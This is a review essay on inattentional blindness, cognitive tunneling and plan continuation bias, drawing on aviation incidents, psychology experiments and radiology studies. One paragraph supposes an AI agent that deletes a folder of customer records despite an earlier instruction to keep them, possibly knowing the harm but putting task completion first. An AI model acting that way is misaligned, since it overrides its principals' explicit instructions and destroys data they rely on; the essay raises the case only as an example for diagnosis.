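# Cognitive tunneling, plan continuation bias and inattentional blindness in human operators, and their counterparts in AI agents

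## Three ways of missing what one would recognize if asked

Inattentional blindness, cognitive tunneling and plan continuation bias are failures of attention and judgment that affect people who know their jobs well. In inattentional blindness, a person fails to notice something in plain view because their attention is on something else. In cognitive tunneling, a person focuses on one display, fault or task for longer than is safe and neglects others that need checking. In plan continuation bias, a person tends to carry on with the original plan after changed conditions call for a new one. Most of the evidence comes from psychology laboratories, cockpits and hospitals. The person would usually recognize the problem at once if asked about it, so a lack of knowledge or care doesn't explain these failures well.

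On the evening of October 21, 2009, Northwest Airlines flight 188, an Airbus A320 with 144 passengers, flew past its destination, Minneapolis, at 37,000 feet. The flight ended safely. The captain had about 20,000 flying hours and the first officer 11,000, according to the investigators' first release, which is reproduced in MPR News' *Flight 188* (2009). The National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* says the cause was a conversation in which the first officer was teaching the captain a new system for choosing monthly schedules. Both had laptops open. The aircraft was out of radio contact for an hour and 17 minutes, and in that time the pilots missed eight text messages from the airline's dispatchers and at least nine messages on their own instruments about the aircraft's position. The captain later guessed that the conversation had lasted about 15 minutes.

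Then a flight attendant called the cockpit to ask when they would land. The cabin crew did not suspect anything was wrong. The captain looked down, found no flight plan on one display, and saw on another that Duluth was to the left and Eau Claire to the right. The first officer called air traffic control immediately.

Some of the cues the crew missed are better evidence of inattention than others. The first officer read back a new radio frequency but never switched to it, probably because dinner and the captain's restroom break interrupted him, so many of the controllers' calls went out on frequencies the crew was not listening to. The laptops could also have covered the main flight and navigation displays, though the captain said his did not. They most likely did not cover the upper screen, where a notice blinks when a dispatcher's message comes in. Neither pilot saw the notice, though the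 first message arrived 40 minutes before the crew came back on the radio.

### What the terms mean

That blinking notice comes close to the definition of inattentional blindness in Noba's *Failures of Awareness*, a textbook chapter by the psychologist Daniel Simons. Under that definition, the thing must be fully visible and unexpected, and the person's attention must be on something else. Psychologists add that the person must be able to identify the thing readily once aware of it, which rules out objects too faint or strange to make out. In Simons's everyday example, a clown rode a unicycle across a college campus, and pedestrians talking on a cell phone were less likely than others to notice him.

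Pilots do expect messages from dispatchers, though, at least in a general way. Cognitive tunneling differs in that it covers the neglect of things a person knows need checking. The usual definition comes from the engineering psychologist Christopher Wickens (2005), in *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management*. A person tunnels by attending to one source of information, one diagnosis or one goal for longer than is best, given the expected harm from neglecting the others. Nobody can therefore say how long is too long without knowing what else needed attention and how much it mattered. Wickens and Yeh (2018), in *Display Compellingness*, a review for the US aviation regulator, see nothing wrong with a main flight display that holds a pilot's gaze while flying in cloud, because the pilot ought to be watching it. Likewise, a driver who studies the dashboard map is tunneling if the cars ahead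 are braking, but not if the car is parked.

*A Touchpad-Based Method for Inducing Attentional Tunneling* (Begault, Christopher and colleagues, 2016) describes a NASA experiment that did not rely on surprise. The researchers asked 16 volunteers to memorize sequences of numbers or colors on a touchpad while listening for a call sign in a stream of spoken numbers. The volunteers knew the call sign would come. The touchpad rewarded them for the sequences but gave no feedback on the listening, and the researchers counted missed call signs as tunneling. They chose this design partly because an experimenter can surprise the same person only so many times.

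Plan continuation bias affects people's decisions more than where they look. Benjamin Berman and Key Dismukes, writing for the Flight Safety Foundation in 2006, describe it as a deep-rooted tendency to continue the original plan even when changing circumstances require a new one. Pilots call it "press-on-itis". It usually occurs during the approach to landing, as when the crew of American Airlines 1420 continued toward Little Rock in 1999 with a thunderstorm closing in. It also occurs outside aviation, as when a family driving to the beach hears halfway there that a storm has come early and drives on. Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos (2006), in *The Limits of Expertise*, call the bias unconscious and think it grows stronger as the end of the task gets closer.

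### From noticing to changing course

A pilot on approach hears a wind report. To act on it, the pilot has to take in the report, recognize that the wind now exceeds the limit, remember that the rule is to go around (break off the approach and climb away for another try), and then do so. Any of these steps can fail even when nothing is wrong with the others.

The sequence draws on *Errors in Aviation Decision Making* (Orasanu and Martin, 1998), which divides a pilot's decision into sizing up the situation and choosing a course of action. Sizing up goes wrong when the crew ignores or misreads a cue, or misjudges the danger or the time left. Choosing goes wrong when the right response does not come to mind, or when the crew does not think through where its choice will lead. Orasanu and Martin give two reasons why a response may not come to mind: the person never knew it, or the circumstances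 worked against recalling it. The second case is unretrieved knowledge, which the person could state if asked but does not use when acting.

Inattentional blindness is a failure at the first step, noticing the cue. A pilot who doesn't see an aircraft on the runway would understand what it meant if they saw it. Cognitive tunneling is mostly a failure at the same step, because a gauge that nobody checks gives the crew no information. But attention can also become fixed on a diagnosis. A crew that has settled on one explanation may see a contrary reading and fail to revise the explanation. This is a fixation error, a failure to understand what the cue means.

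Plan continuation bias sometimes acts at the last step, where the crew knows what the cues mean and carries on regardless. Dismukes and colleagues add that it may also keep people from noticing subtle signs that conditions have changed, so it can act at the first step too. When an accident report describes a crew landing in a storm, the landing alone does not show whether they missed the signs, misjudged them, forgot the alternative or chose to continue, and each of these would need a different remedy.

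### Overlaps, and the loose use of "tunneling"

All three failures can occur in one event. Wickens and Yeh mention a pilot who focuses so closely on a flight guidance display that he or she misses information about visibility, and then lands when a go-around was the right decision. The fixation on the display is cognitive tunneling. If the pilot also fails to see another aircraft standing on the runway, that is inattentional blindness. The landing will probably be recorded in the statistics as plan continuation. Because the terms describe different parts of the same event, the question of which one "really" caused it may have no answer.

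Another term, cognitive lockup, means finishing one task before turning to a more urgent one, and it overlaps with both tunneling and plan continuation bias. *Failure to switch tasks due to cognitive lockup in airline pilots* (Singh, 2025) describes a scenario from a project that modeled crew behavior. A pilot is watching a thunderstorm near the destination when an engine fails. The pilot notices and understands the failure but keeps watching the storm for a while. Singh calls for controlled studies to separate lockup from related concepts, which suggests that no one has done so yet.

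"Tunneling" is the most loosely used of these terms. Wickens and Yeh use "attentional tunneling" for attention to a place in the physical world and "cognitive tunneling" for attention to one task among several. They list three signs of either: looking at a display for longer than models of good scanning predict, staying on one task until others suffer, and making a clearly wrong decision because of a focus on the wrong cue. Someone could easily show one of these without the other two. *Investigating the role of flight phase and task difficulty* (2024), a simulator study of pilots with few flying hours, defines cognitive tunneling as looking outside the cockpit for at least ten seconds without a break. That can be good or bad flying, depending on what the instruments are doing in the meantime. Sources also disagree about how tunneling relates to inattentional blindness. Begault and colleagues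 treat the two as related, while *Benefits of Zero-Phase or Linear Phase Filters to Design Multiscale Entropy* (2024), a signal-processing paper, treats inattentional blindness as one of the two main types of tunneling.

The term "tunneling" is also used in research on poverty. In 2012 Shah and colleagues published a study of a shooting game in which some players had few shots and others had many. The "poor" players aimed for longer and borrowed more shots at a very high interest rate, and Shah and colleagues concluded that scarcity narrows attention. *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity* (tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan, 2026) reanalyzed the data. On the first three shots of each level, the only ones both groups could take, aiming for longer had not produced a better score. The poor players also faced the choice of whether to borrow on 45 percent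 of levels, against 2 percent for the rich players. The rules of the game could therefore account for the behavior without any change in attention. In a cockpit, too, a pilot can miss a cue for reasons other than attention, such as a laptop lid covering the display.

### Between ignorance and indifference

The pilots of flight 188 had the right answer within moments of the attendant's question. The question contained no new information about flying and no new reason to care where they were, so they must already have had the knowledge and the concern, and the question only drew their attention. All three failures meet the same test, which is that the person identifies the problem when somebody points it out.

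Asking a direct question can distinguish distraction from ignorance and indifference. Suppose three cooks each put peanut sauce on a plate for a guest with a peanut allergy. The ignorant cook does not know that the sauce contains peanuts. The distracted cook knows, and heard about the allergy an hour ago, but is dealing with a pan on fire. The indifferent cook knows and remembers, but finds a separate plate too much trouble. If someone asks, as the plates leave the kitchen, whether the food is safe for the guest, the ignorant cook says yes in good faith, the distracted cook takes the plate back, and the indifferent cook shrugs or lies.

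Lying is hard to rule out because an honest "I never saw it" sounds just like a dishonest one. A jury convicted a Boston police officer of lying after he claimed not to have seen a brutal beating that he had run past while chasing a murder suspect. Chabris and colleagues later staged a fight beside a path and had volunteers jog past it behind an experimenter. Simons reports in Noba that 65 percent missed the fight at night and 44 percent missed it in daylight. The experiment cannot settle what the officer saw, but it makes his story believable and shows how easily a jury can mistake inattention for lying.

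Investigators can make the same mistake about pilots. Dismukes and colleagues call it a myth that an expert's error on a familiar task shows a lack of skill, vigilance or conscientiousness. They consider all three essential but not enough to prevent error. In their Flight Safety Foundation article, Berman and Dismukes likewise object to the word "complacency" because it labels the error without explaining it.

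Plan continuation bias fits this middle ground least well. Orasanu and Martin observe that organizational and social goals, such as arriving on time, often appear to outweigh safety when conditions are ambiguous. A captain who knowingly makes that trade is partly indifferent to the risk. Berman and Dismukes suspect that pilots may overweight schedule and cost without realizing it, in which case a direct question ("What if the storm gets there first?") should change the decision. If the crew has already asked itself that question and flies on, inattention is a poor explanation.

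The same question now arises about AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools. It runs a command, reads the result, and then produces the next command. Its context is the text and images available to it at each step, including its instructions and the results so far. Suppose an agent asked to free up space on a server deletes a folder of customer records, although a file it opened ten steps earlier contained an instruction to keep them. The model may have lacked the knowledge needed to see that the deletion was harmful. The instruction may have been in the context but had no effect on the choice. Or the model may have registered the harm and deleted the folder anyway, because finishing the job carried more weight. The damage is the same in all three cases, but they need different fixes. A well-timed reminder might fix the second problem but would do little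 about the third. Telling the cases apart takes probes built for the purpose. The term "inattention" is borrowed from psychology, and because an agent has no eyes to direct and does not get tired, experiments are needed to show whether the term fits.

### Where the ideas came from

The laboratory work began in the 1950s, when psychologists played different speech into each ear through headphones and asked people to repeat what they heard in one ear. The listeners could fail to notice that the voice in the other ear had switched to another language. In 1975 Ulric Neisser and Robert Becklen made a visual version by superimposing two films, one of a hand-clapping game and one of people passing a ball. Viewers who counted the events in one film often missed odd events in the other, such as the clappers stopping to shake hands. Other researchers dismissed these results because the transparent,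 overlapping figures looked ghostly, and for nearly 20 years nobody built on the method. Arien Mack and Irvin Rock named the phenomenon in the 1990s and used the name as the title of their 1998 book, *Inattentional Blindness*. A year later Simons and Christopher Chabris published the video of a gorilla among basketball players that made it famous.

Aviation researchers encountered similar problems in practical work. Wickens and Yeh trace one early worry to a 1980 simulator study of head-up displays, which project flight data into the pilot's forward view. The worry was that pilots absorbed in the data might miss events on the runway behind it. Neville Moray, who had run some of the headphone experiments in the 1950s, later defined cognitive lockup with a colleague, Rotenberg.

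In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 airline accidents in which the crew's behavior had played a part, and found tactical decision errors in 25 of them. Orasanu and Martin, at NASA's Ames Research Center, examined those cases and found that crews commonly continued with the original plan when conditions suggested another course. Dismukes and colleagues, also working with NASA Ames, then studied the 19 US airline accidents between 1991 and 2000 that investigators had attributed mainly to crew error. For each accident, they asked why any crew in that position, knowing only what the accident crew knew, might have done the same.

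## How focused attention hides visible but unexpected things

In a typical laboratory demonstration of inattentional blindness, volunteers do a task that takes concentration, an extra object appears in plain view without warning, and the experimenter then asks whether they noticed anything. Most of the research uses either Mack and Rock's version, in which the object is usually visible for a fifth of a second, or Simons and Chabris's, in which it stays visible for several seconds.

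### The cross task

In Mack and Rock's task, a volunteer looks at the center of a screen and a cross appears for 200 milliseconds. One arm is slightly longer than the other, and the volunteer has to say which. After a few rounds comes the critical trial, in which a small shape appears along with the cross. The volunteer answers the usual question about the cross, and then the experimenter asks whether anything was there that hadn't been there before. In some of the experiments, more than 80 percent of people said no.

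Kreitz, Furley and colleagues (2015), in *Inattentional Blindness and Individual Differences in Cognitive Abilities*, ran a version with tighter controls. They made the task about equally hard for everyone by adjusting the shorter arm until each volunteer judged about 79 percent of the crosses correctly. On the critical trial, a gray square about as wide as a little finger at arm's length appeared either close to the middle of the cross or well away from it. Volunteers who said they had seen nothing still had to guess which quarter of the screen the object was in and which of six shapes it was.

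The square appeared in two more trials. In one, volunteers judged the cross as before, but now they knew that something extra might turn up. In the other, the full-attention control, the experimenters told them to ignore the cross and look only for the extra object. Without this control, a miss on the critical trial could just mean that the square was too faint or too brief to see. Kreitz and colleagues dropped four of their 123 volunteers for failing it. Some researchers criticize this practice because someone who misses an object even when looking for it may also be inattentive, and excluding such people makes inattentional blindness look rarer than it is.

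### The gorilla and the bouncing squares

A blink could explain some of the misses at a fifth of a second, but people also miss things that stay in view for much longer. In Simons and Chabris's film, a team in white shirts and a team in black shirts pass basketballs, and the viewer counts the passes made by the team in white. A woman in a gorilla suit walks through the game and stays in view for about five seconds. Roughly half of viewers say afterwards that they noticed nothing unusual, and a harder counting task makes people less likely to notice her.

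Changing one thing at a time in a film is difficult, so Steven Most and colleagues moved the design onto a computer. Their volunteers counted how often certain moving shapes bounced off the edges of a window. On the critical trial, an extra shape crossed the window. The experimenter can change the color, shape or path of that extra object and keep everything else the same.

### Why each person gets only one critical trial

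Asking people whether they noticed anything unusual tells them that something unusual may appear. They can then reserve a little attention for it, so the object is no longer unexpected. Most experiments therefore collect only one critical trial from each person, which gives a single yes or no.

This makes the results harder to interpret than they look. If half the viewers miss the gorilla, perhaps half of all people would always miss it, perhaps everyone would miss it half the time, or the truth may be somewhere in between. Psychologists would normally test the same people again to find out, but here they can't.

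### What people are set to see, and how busy they are

One of the two main explanations for why people miss the object is attentional set, the features or categories a person is prepared to notice because the task calls for them. Someone counting white shapes is ready to notice white things and actively ignores black ones, so they also ignore an unexpected black object. Most and colleagues developed this account through their experiments with bouncing shapes.

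In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025), volunteers counted the bounces of either black or white squares for 17 seconds. On the critical trial, a black or white circle or triangle also crossed most volunteers' displays for five seconds. Of these volunteers, 29 percent missed the extra object when it matched the color they were counting, and 87 percent missed it when it matched the color they were ignoring. *The influence of attention set working memory capacity and expectations* (Kreitz, 2015), a study of 120 participants, also found that people were less likely to notice objects that differed from the ones they were attending to.

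The other explanation is load. Attention is limited, and a demanding main task leaves little of it for anything else. Matias, Belletier and colleagues (2022), in *The role of perceptual and cognitive load on inattentional blindness*, treat this as the classic explanation. Researchers distinguish perceptual load, which is how much the task makes a person look at, from cognitive load, which is how much it makes them keep in mind. If load is the cause, a busy person should miss more things regardless of their appearance, whereas an attentional set should hide some objects and make others easier to notice.

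A 2022 meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* pooled 317 effect sizes from 81 studies of the two accounts. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of missing the object in two conditions, was 3.26 for attentional set (95 percent confidence interval 2.33 to 4.57) and 1.75 for load (1.10 to 2.79). At these ratios, if half of people miss an object that fits their attentional set, about 77 percent would miss one that doesn't. If half miss an object under light load, about 64 percent would miss it under heavy load.

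The difference between the two estimates was not statistically significant, so it does not establish that attentional set matters more. Effects also varied widely within each category. The odds ratio was 5.02 for sets based on simple features such as color, 2.64 for sets based on meaning, and 1.90 for sets that people seem to bring with them. It was 2.55 for perceptual load and 1.67 for cognitive load. The load estimate also depended on whether researchers had excluded people who failed the full-attention control. The experiment with black and white squares by Nartker and colleagues works out to an odds ratio of about 16, so it illustrates attentional set vividly but greatly exceeds the usual size of the effect.

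The two accounts are compatible. A driver looking for a blue street sign in heavy traffic has both a narrow attentional set and a high load, and either could make the driver miss a cyclist.

### Ability barely predicts who notices

If some people were reliably better at noticing unexpected things, airlines and hospitals might want to test for it. Kreitz and colleagues gave volunteers tests that included three of working memory (the ability to hold and use information over a few seconds), two of how widely they could spread their attention, and one of how well they could ignore distractors. They used four versions of the noticing task, brief or moving, with the unexpected object near the focus of attention or far from it. In three versions, none of the measures predicted who would notice the object. In the brief version with the object near the focus of attention, people with more working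 memory did somewhat better, but the link was weak. Noticing the object in the brief task was also only weakly related to noticing one in the moving task.

*Individual differences in inattentional blindness* (2024) covers 74 samples and reports separate meta-analyses for 14 cognitive and 19 personality measures. They gave little evidence that ability or personality predicts who notices unexpected things, but most measures had only a few small samples.

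A real trait could exist despite these null results, because two measures can't be expected to correlate more strongly than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a single critical trial had a reliability of 0.1 as a measure of someone's general tendency to notice things, and an ability test had a reliability of 0.9, the highest expected correlation would be 0.3, even if the underlying traits were identical. Frischkorn (2024), in *Are individual difference in inattentional blindness related to cognitive abilities*, recommended the plan for a larger study before its data collection began. In that plan, each person does three different noticing tasks, which should help to separate a weak trait from a noisy measurement.

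### The search for hidden processing

These miss rates all depend on people reporting that they noticed nothing. Those people might still have taken in something about the object, and researchers have looked for signs of this in how they do the main task.

In the best-known attempt, from 1997, Cathleen Moore and Howard Egeth asked people which of two lines was longer while background dots formed a pattern that creates an optical illusion. People did not report the pattern, but identical lines looked different in length to them, as the illusion predicts. Wood and Simons repeated the experiment in 2019 with 165 people and found an effect of about the same size. Critics had pointed out that the dots were so close to the lines that people may have been attending to them. Wood and Simons also tried to repeat Mack and Rock's finding that an unnoticed word made people more likely to complete a fragment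 with that word, but they found no such effect with 216 people.

In 2020, Nobre, de Melo and colleagues pooled 51 experiments of this kind in *Implicit Processing During Inattentional Blindness* and concluded that people process objects they fail to report. The average correlation was about 0.35. But small studies tended to have large effects, as happens when studies that find nothing go unpublished. After Nobre and colleagues filled in 26 apparently missing results, the estimate fell to 0.18. In 2022, Nobre, de Melo and David Shanks applied other corrections and found the data consistent with no overall processing of unreported objects. They called for large studies with analysis plans registered in advance.

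The 2020 review also shows that the measured rate of awareness depends on the question people are asked. On average, 57 percent counted as aware when they only had to say they had noticed something, and 37 percent when they also had to identify the object. The group as a whole was aware of the object more often than chance would predict under the first measure but not the second, so researchers using the first could not call processing of the object unconscious.

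### What a "no" is worth

Nartker and colleagues recruited about 25,000 people online for five experiments and, after exclusions, analyzed the answers of about 19,000. The first experiment used the cross task with 374 people. On the fourth trial a red line appeared at the left or right edge of the display, and 107 people (28.6 percent) said they had noticed nothing unusual. The experimenters then told everyone that there had been a red line and asked which side it was on. Of the 107, 63.6 percent chose the correct side, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

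People who had some idea where the line was may have said they hadn't noticed it because they were unsure, or because they doubted that a thin line counted as unusual. They may also have expected a follow-up question they couldn't answer, or worried that noticing the line would look like neglecting the cross. A "no" therefore depends both on what people saw and on how sure they want to be before saying yes.

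Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, separates the two. It treats each look as giving the observer some amount of evidence. On average there is more evidence when the object is present, but it varies randomly in both cases. The observer says yes when the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion. To estimate sensitivity and criterion separately, the experimenter needs the hit rate H, the share of yes answers when the object was there, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of yes answers when it was not. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then

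sensitivity: d' = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

If d' is 0, people say yes just as often when the object is absent as when it is present. If c is 0, they lean neither way, and if c is positive, they lean towards no. The formulas apply to anything that gives yes or no answers, including AI agents.

Most studies of inattentional blindness did not measure the false alarm rate F, because they showed every participant the object. In their second experiment, Nartker and colleagues showed a third of their volunteers no line and asked them the same question. They report d' = 1.81 and c = 0.31, which are enough to calculate F and the hit rate H. The value of c means that z(H) + z(F) = −0.62. Adding d', which is z(H) − z(F), gives 2z(H) = 1.19, so z(H) is about 0.6 and H is about 72 percent. Subtracting d' from −0.62 gives 2z(F) = −2.43, so z(F) is about −1.2 and F is about 11 percent.

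With the same sensitivity and no bias towards answering "no", observers would have had a hit rate of about 82 percent and a false alarm rate of 18 percent. On this model, caution accounts for about a third of the 28 percent who missed the line. In the fourth experiment, with the black and white squares, d' was 1.33 and c was 0.85. Neutral observers would have missed the object about 25 percent of the time instead of 57, so caution accounts for more than half of the misses.

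These calculations assume the model is right, but the same two rates also fit an all-or-nothing account. Suppose 69 percent of the people in the second experiment saw the line clearly and said yes. The other 31 percent saw nothing, but 11 percent of them said yes anyway. The hit rate is then 0.69 + 0.31 × 0.11, or 72 percent, without anyone underreporting what they saw. Because each person answers only once, Nartker and colleagues have to treat the crowd as one observer, which they call a "super subject". Its d' and c can't distinguish a crowd in which everyone sees a little from one in which some people see clearly and others see nothing. The guesses about side and color are better evidence, because they show that at least some of the people who said no had information about the object.

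### Blind, or unsure?

Those guesses have two main interpretations. In the traditional one, people who miss the object have no awareness of it, and the correct guesses come from a minority who saw it but said they hadn't, or from processing outside awareness. Nartker and colleagues prefer the other interpretation, in which inattention reduces awareness without eliminating it, and people underreport the little they have.

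In the reviews that *eLife* published with *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, one reviewer took the traditional view and estimated how many of the people who said they had noticed nothing had in fact noticed something. In the first experiment, 39 of the 107 people who said no chose the wrong side. If they were guessing, about 39 others would have guessed right by chance, which leaves about 29 who knew the correct side. Counting those 29 as having noticed lowers the rate of inattentional blindness from 28.6 to 20.9 percent. The reviewer did the same for the other experiments.

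| Experiment | Main task | Feature guessed | Said they noticed nothing | After the reviewer's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cross | Side | 28.6% | 20.9% |
| 2 | Cross | Color | 27.7% | 23.0% |
| 3 | Cross | Side | 30.9% | 27.3% |
| 4 | Bouncing squares | Shape | 57.3% | 52.6% |
| 5 | Bouncing squares | Shape | 29.0% | 26.4% |

The fifth experiment was the largest, with 10,830 people, and the effect was small. The extra object was bright orange or green and crossed the display over several seconds. People who denied noticing it had a sensitivity of 0.12 for its color and 0.23 for its shape, which is roughly 52 and 55 percent correct where guessing gives 50. They did no better than chance at reporting which side it had been on.

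Nartker and colleagues reject the reviewer's arithmetic because it sorts people into those who saw and those who didn't. They compare it to saying that someone who spots a faint patch in noise 70 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50, sees the patch perfectly on 40 percent of trials and guesses on the rest. They think it far more likely that the person gets some weak information on every trial. That view is well supported for faint patches, but the experiments don't settle whether it holds for a crowd of distracted people who each answer once.

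The sharpest disagreement concerns the third experiment, in which people also rated their confidence. The 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing still guessed the line's side better than chance, with a d' of 0.34. The reviewer suspected that some had misread the confidence scale, because 18 of them then said they were highly confident about the side, and 14 of those 18 were right. The reviewer argued that without those 14, the group would probably fall to chance. Nartker and colleagues replied that someone can be sure that nothing appeared and also sure that, if something did, it was on the left. They added that very few of the people who confidently said they had noticed something gave low confidence about the side, so misreading of the scale must have been rare.

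Removing only the people who were right would bias the result, and removing all 18 would leave roughly 57 percent correct, which is about the most that chance would allow. The 601 people who were moderately confident that they had noticed nothing also did no better than chance, with a d' of 0.05. If confidence tracked how much people had seen, they should have done better than the highly confident group. These data are therefore weak evidence that even people who are certain they saw nothing saw something.

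The reviewer also pointed out that the experiments had no full-attention control, so there is no measure of how well online volunteers would detect the object if they were looking for it. Nartker and colleagues answered that researchers had used these tasks many times with such controls, and that hardly anyone would miss an orange shape on the screen for five seconds if told to look for it. This answer is persuasive for the fifth experiment, but less so for a thin line shown for a fifth of a second at the edge of a display of unknown size.

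Another reviewer objected that the field had never relied on a single yes-or-no question. More than a dozen well-known studies, including the gorilla study and the staged fight beside the jogging path, asked several follow-up questions. Nartker and colleagues replied that most of these were also yes-or-no questions, and that people may not like to take back an earlier answer. They also noted that researchers often used follow-ups to count more people as blind, such as those who said they had seen something but couldn't describe it.

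The same reviewer asked whether the correct guesses could be a form of subliminal perception, as when people guess correctly about a word flashed too briefly to see. Nartker and colleagues think that a deliberate judgment about an object's color or side is good evidence of conscious sight unless there is a special reason to doubt it. But they revised the paper to call their claim about awareness tentative and to make their claim about sensitivity the main one. *eLife*'s editors first rated the evidence incomplete, but called it convincing in the final version.

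People may also see the object but forget it before they are asked about it. In *Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness*, Rensink (2025) still considers it an open question whether the phenomenon is a kind of blindness or amnesia, and whether it comes from a lack of attention or of expectation. Nartker and colleagues think forgetting can't be the whole explanation, since people who said they hadn't noticed anything could still report some of the object's features afterwards.

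The second reviewer also asked what this means for radiologists who overlook a gorilla in a lung scan. If some of them could then guess which lung it was in, then on the graded view they saw it a little, but not clearly enough to look again.

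## Expert observers who miss large findings, and how well the results hold up

The gorilla in the lung scan comes from an experiment that Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe published in 2013. Most people who had missed a gorilla in earlier experiments were volunteers counting basketball passes, which is not a professional task. People who search images every working day might do better.

### A gorilla among the lung nodules

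A chest CT scan is a stack of images, each showing one slice of the body, and a radiologist reads it by scrolling up and down. Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to find lung nodules, small growths that can be early cancers, in five such stacks. Each stack held about ten nodules, and the radiologists had about three minutes to read it. In the last stack, the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla into five of the 239 slices. The gorilla measured 29 by 50 millimeters, 48 times the size of an average nodule, and faded in and out as the radiologist scrolled past.

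The researchers then asked the radiologists three increasingly specific questions about what they had noticed. Twenty of the 24 had not seen a gorilla. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a 2016 review, they had spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the slices that contained it, and the eye tracker showed that 12 of the 20 had looked directly at it. When the researchers showed them the picture afterwards, all 24 saw the gorilla. It was therefore not too faint to see, though it is easier to find in a still picture than while scrolling.

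Eight of the 20 radiologists who missed the gorilla may never have looked at it, so their failure could lie in how they searched. The other 12 looked at it and still did not notice it. If the four who noticed it also looked straight at it, then three-quarters of the 16 who looked missed it.

The gorilla's dark color may have made radiologists less likely to notice it, because they view lungs with the contrast set so that nodules look bright. People searching for bright things may filter out dark ones, as the volunteers counting white squares did. In *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) suggest that radiologists searching for something light might notice a light anomaly more readily than a dark one. Drew and colleagues used only a dark gorilla, so their data can't be used to test this.

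The researchers also gave the task to 25 people with no medical training, and none of them noticed the gorilla. The radiologists were far better at finding nodules, though they found only 55 percent on average, according to Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022), in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* Four of the 24 radiologists noticed the gorilla, which is weak evidence that training helps people see it. If training made no difference, all four people who noticed would be radiologists about one time in 20. The sample is also too small to pin down the radiologists' miss rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 64 to 93 percent. The experiment does establish that experts doing a familiar task can miss something huge.

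### A breast mass that nobody was looking for

Real lung scans don't contain gorillas, and missing one harms no patient. In *The invisible breast cancer*, Williams, Carrigan, Auffermann and colleagues, including Drew (2021), used signs of disease instead. They asked 50 radiologists to mark lung nodules in seven chest scans, three of which contained nodules. The last scan also showed a 9.1-centimeter breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three of the 50 did not report the mass, and 15 did not report the lymph nodes.

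A second group of 30 radiologists got a list of abnormalities to check for, including breast masses. Only one of them (3 percent) missed the mass, compared with 66 percent of the radiologists whose job was to find nodules. *Inattentional blindness in radiology*, by Lavender and Greer, reports that the list had six options. The comparison is much better evidence that the finding was easy to see than anything in the gorilla experiment. It doesn't show why the list helped, though, because the list both told radiologists that a breast mass was possible and changed their job from finding one kind of thing to checking for six.

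Williams and colleagues kept the nodule search, the scrolling, the professional observers and the surprise on the last scan. They changed what the surprise was, used two surprises instead of one, and added the group with the list. Their study therefore supports the general claim that radiologists miss large things they aren't searching for, but it provides little evidence on whether 83 percent was the right figure for the gorilla.

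More people missed the larger of the two findings. Hults and colleagues point out that the breast mass lay outside the chest wall, while the radiologists were searching inside it. If that is why they missed it, a finding's size mattered less than whether it lay where they were looking.

Lauren Williams told the University of Utah that many of the radiologists were surprised to learn they had missed something. This fits the pattern in which people recognize a problem once someone else points it out.

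Similar misses happen in hospitals. Hults and colleagues describe a comparison of brain MRI readings for 60 patients with known lesions. The neuroradiologists doing the routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients, while two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in 55.5 patients on average. In another case, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists overlooked signs of iron poisoning from a piece of metal in the eye when asked whether the patient had a melanoma. In one patient, a 15-centimeter piece of catheter went unnoticed for 12 years, despite X-rays and CT scans that could have revealed it. These cases show that people miss things that are visible in hindsight, but they can't show why.

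### When finding one thing hides the next

Radiologists have long known of an outwardly similar error. After finding one abnormality in an image, they become more likely to miss a second. They call this satisfaction of search, because the original explanation was that searchers feel satisfied once they find something and stop looking. Psychologists now often use the term "subsequent search misses", which doesn't imply a cause.

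Suppose a radiologist looking for fractures in an X-ray of a hand finds one in the thumb and overlooks another in the little finger. This error is called satisfaction of search. It differs from inattentional blindness because the radiologist was looking for fractures, so the second one was not unexpected. Hults and colleagues note that people who do better on vigilance tests miss fewer second targets, and that conscientiousness predicts how many targets airport baggage screeners miss. Ability tests barely predict who notices something unexpected. A hospital could therefore hope to reduce satisfaction of search partly by selecting staff on such traits, but would have much less reason to expect this to reduce inattentional blindness.

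The two errors are hard to separate in the radiology experiments. Each of Drew's scans contained about ten nodules, and the gorilla appeared near one of them. Someone who had just marked that nodule might have moved on. In the scan with the breast mass, a radiologist who saw the swollen lymph nodes might have looked for other problems, which would raise the rate at which people noticed the mass, or stopped looking, which would lower it. Williams and colleagues' published figures don't show which finding each radiologist saw first.

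### Anesthesiologists, written reports and a gun

The largest group of observers had the lowest rate of noticing. For *Inattentional blindness in anesthesiology*, De Cassai, Negro and colleagues (2021) posted a survey in Facebook groups for anesthesiologists. It described five patients awaiting minor surgery, each with a chest X-ray, a heart tracing and blood results, and asked respondents how they would manage the anesthesia. The fifth X-ray had a gorilla's face in the shadow of the heart. Of the 699 anesthesiologists and trainees who completed the survey, 34 (4.9 percent) noticed it. The scoring was generous, since it also counted respondents who named the wrong animal or called the heart's shadow abnormal.

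De Cassai and colleagues had checked beforehand that the gorilla was visible, including on phone screens. But respondents had reasons not to look closely. Pilot testers finished the survey in less than five minutes, which is under a minute per patient. The first four patients all had the same normal X-ray, so by the fifth a respondent may well have recognized it and skipped ahead. The researchers did not control how long anyone viewed the image, and they acknowledge that they couldn't tell how seriously people took the cases. The 95 percent miss rate therefore probably includes many people who barely glanced at the picture.

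Physicians can also miss a sentence that does not belong in a written report. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, gave 90 physicians at teaching conferences four written radiology reports and three minutes for each. The physicians had to describe any abnormalities, grade them and suggest what to do next. One report contained an out-of-place sentence. For some physicians, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, beginning "Don't blink", between two remarks about the spine. For others, it was a statement that the patient's pupils reacted normally to light, which makes sense in a physical examination but not in a report on a chest scan.

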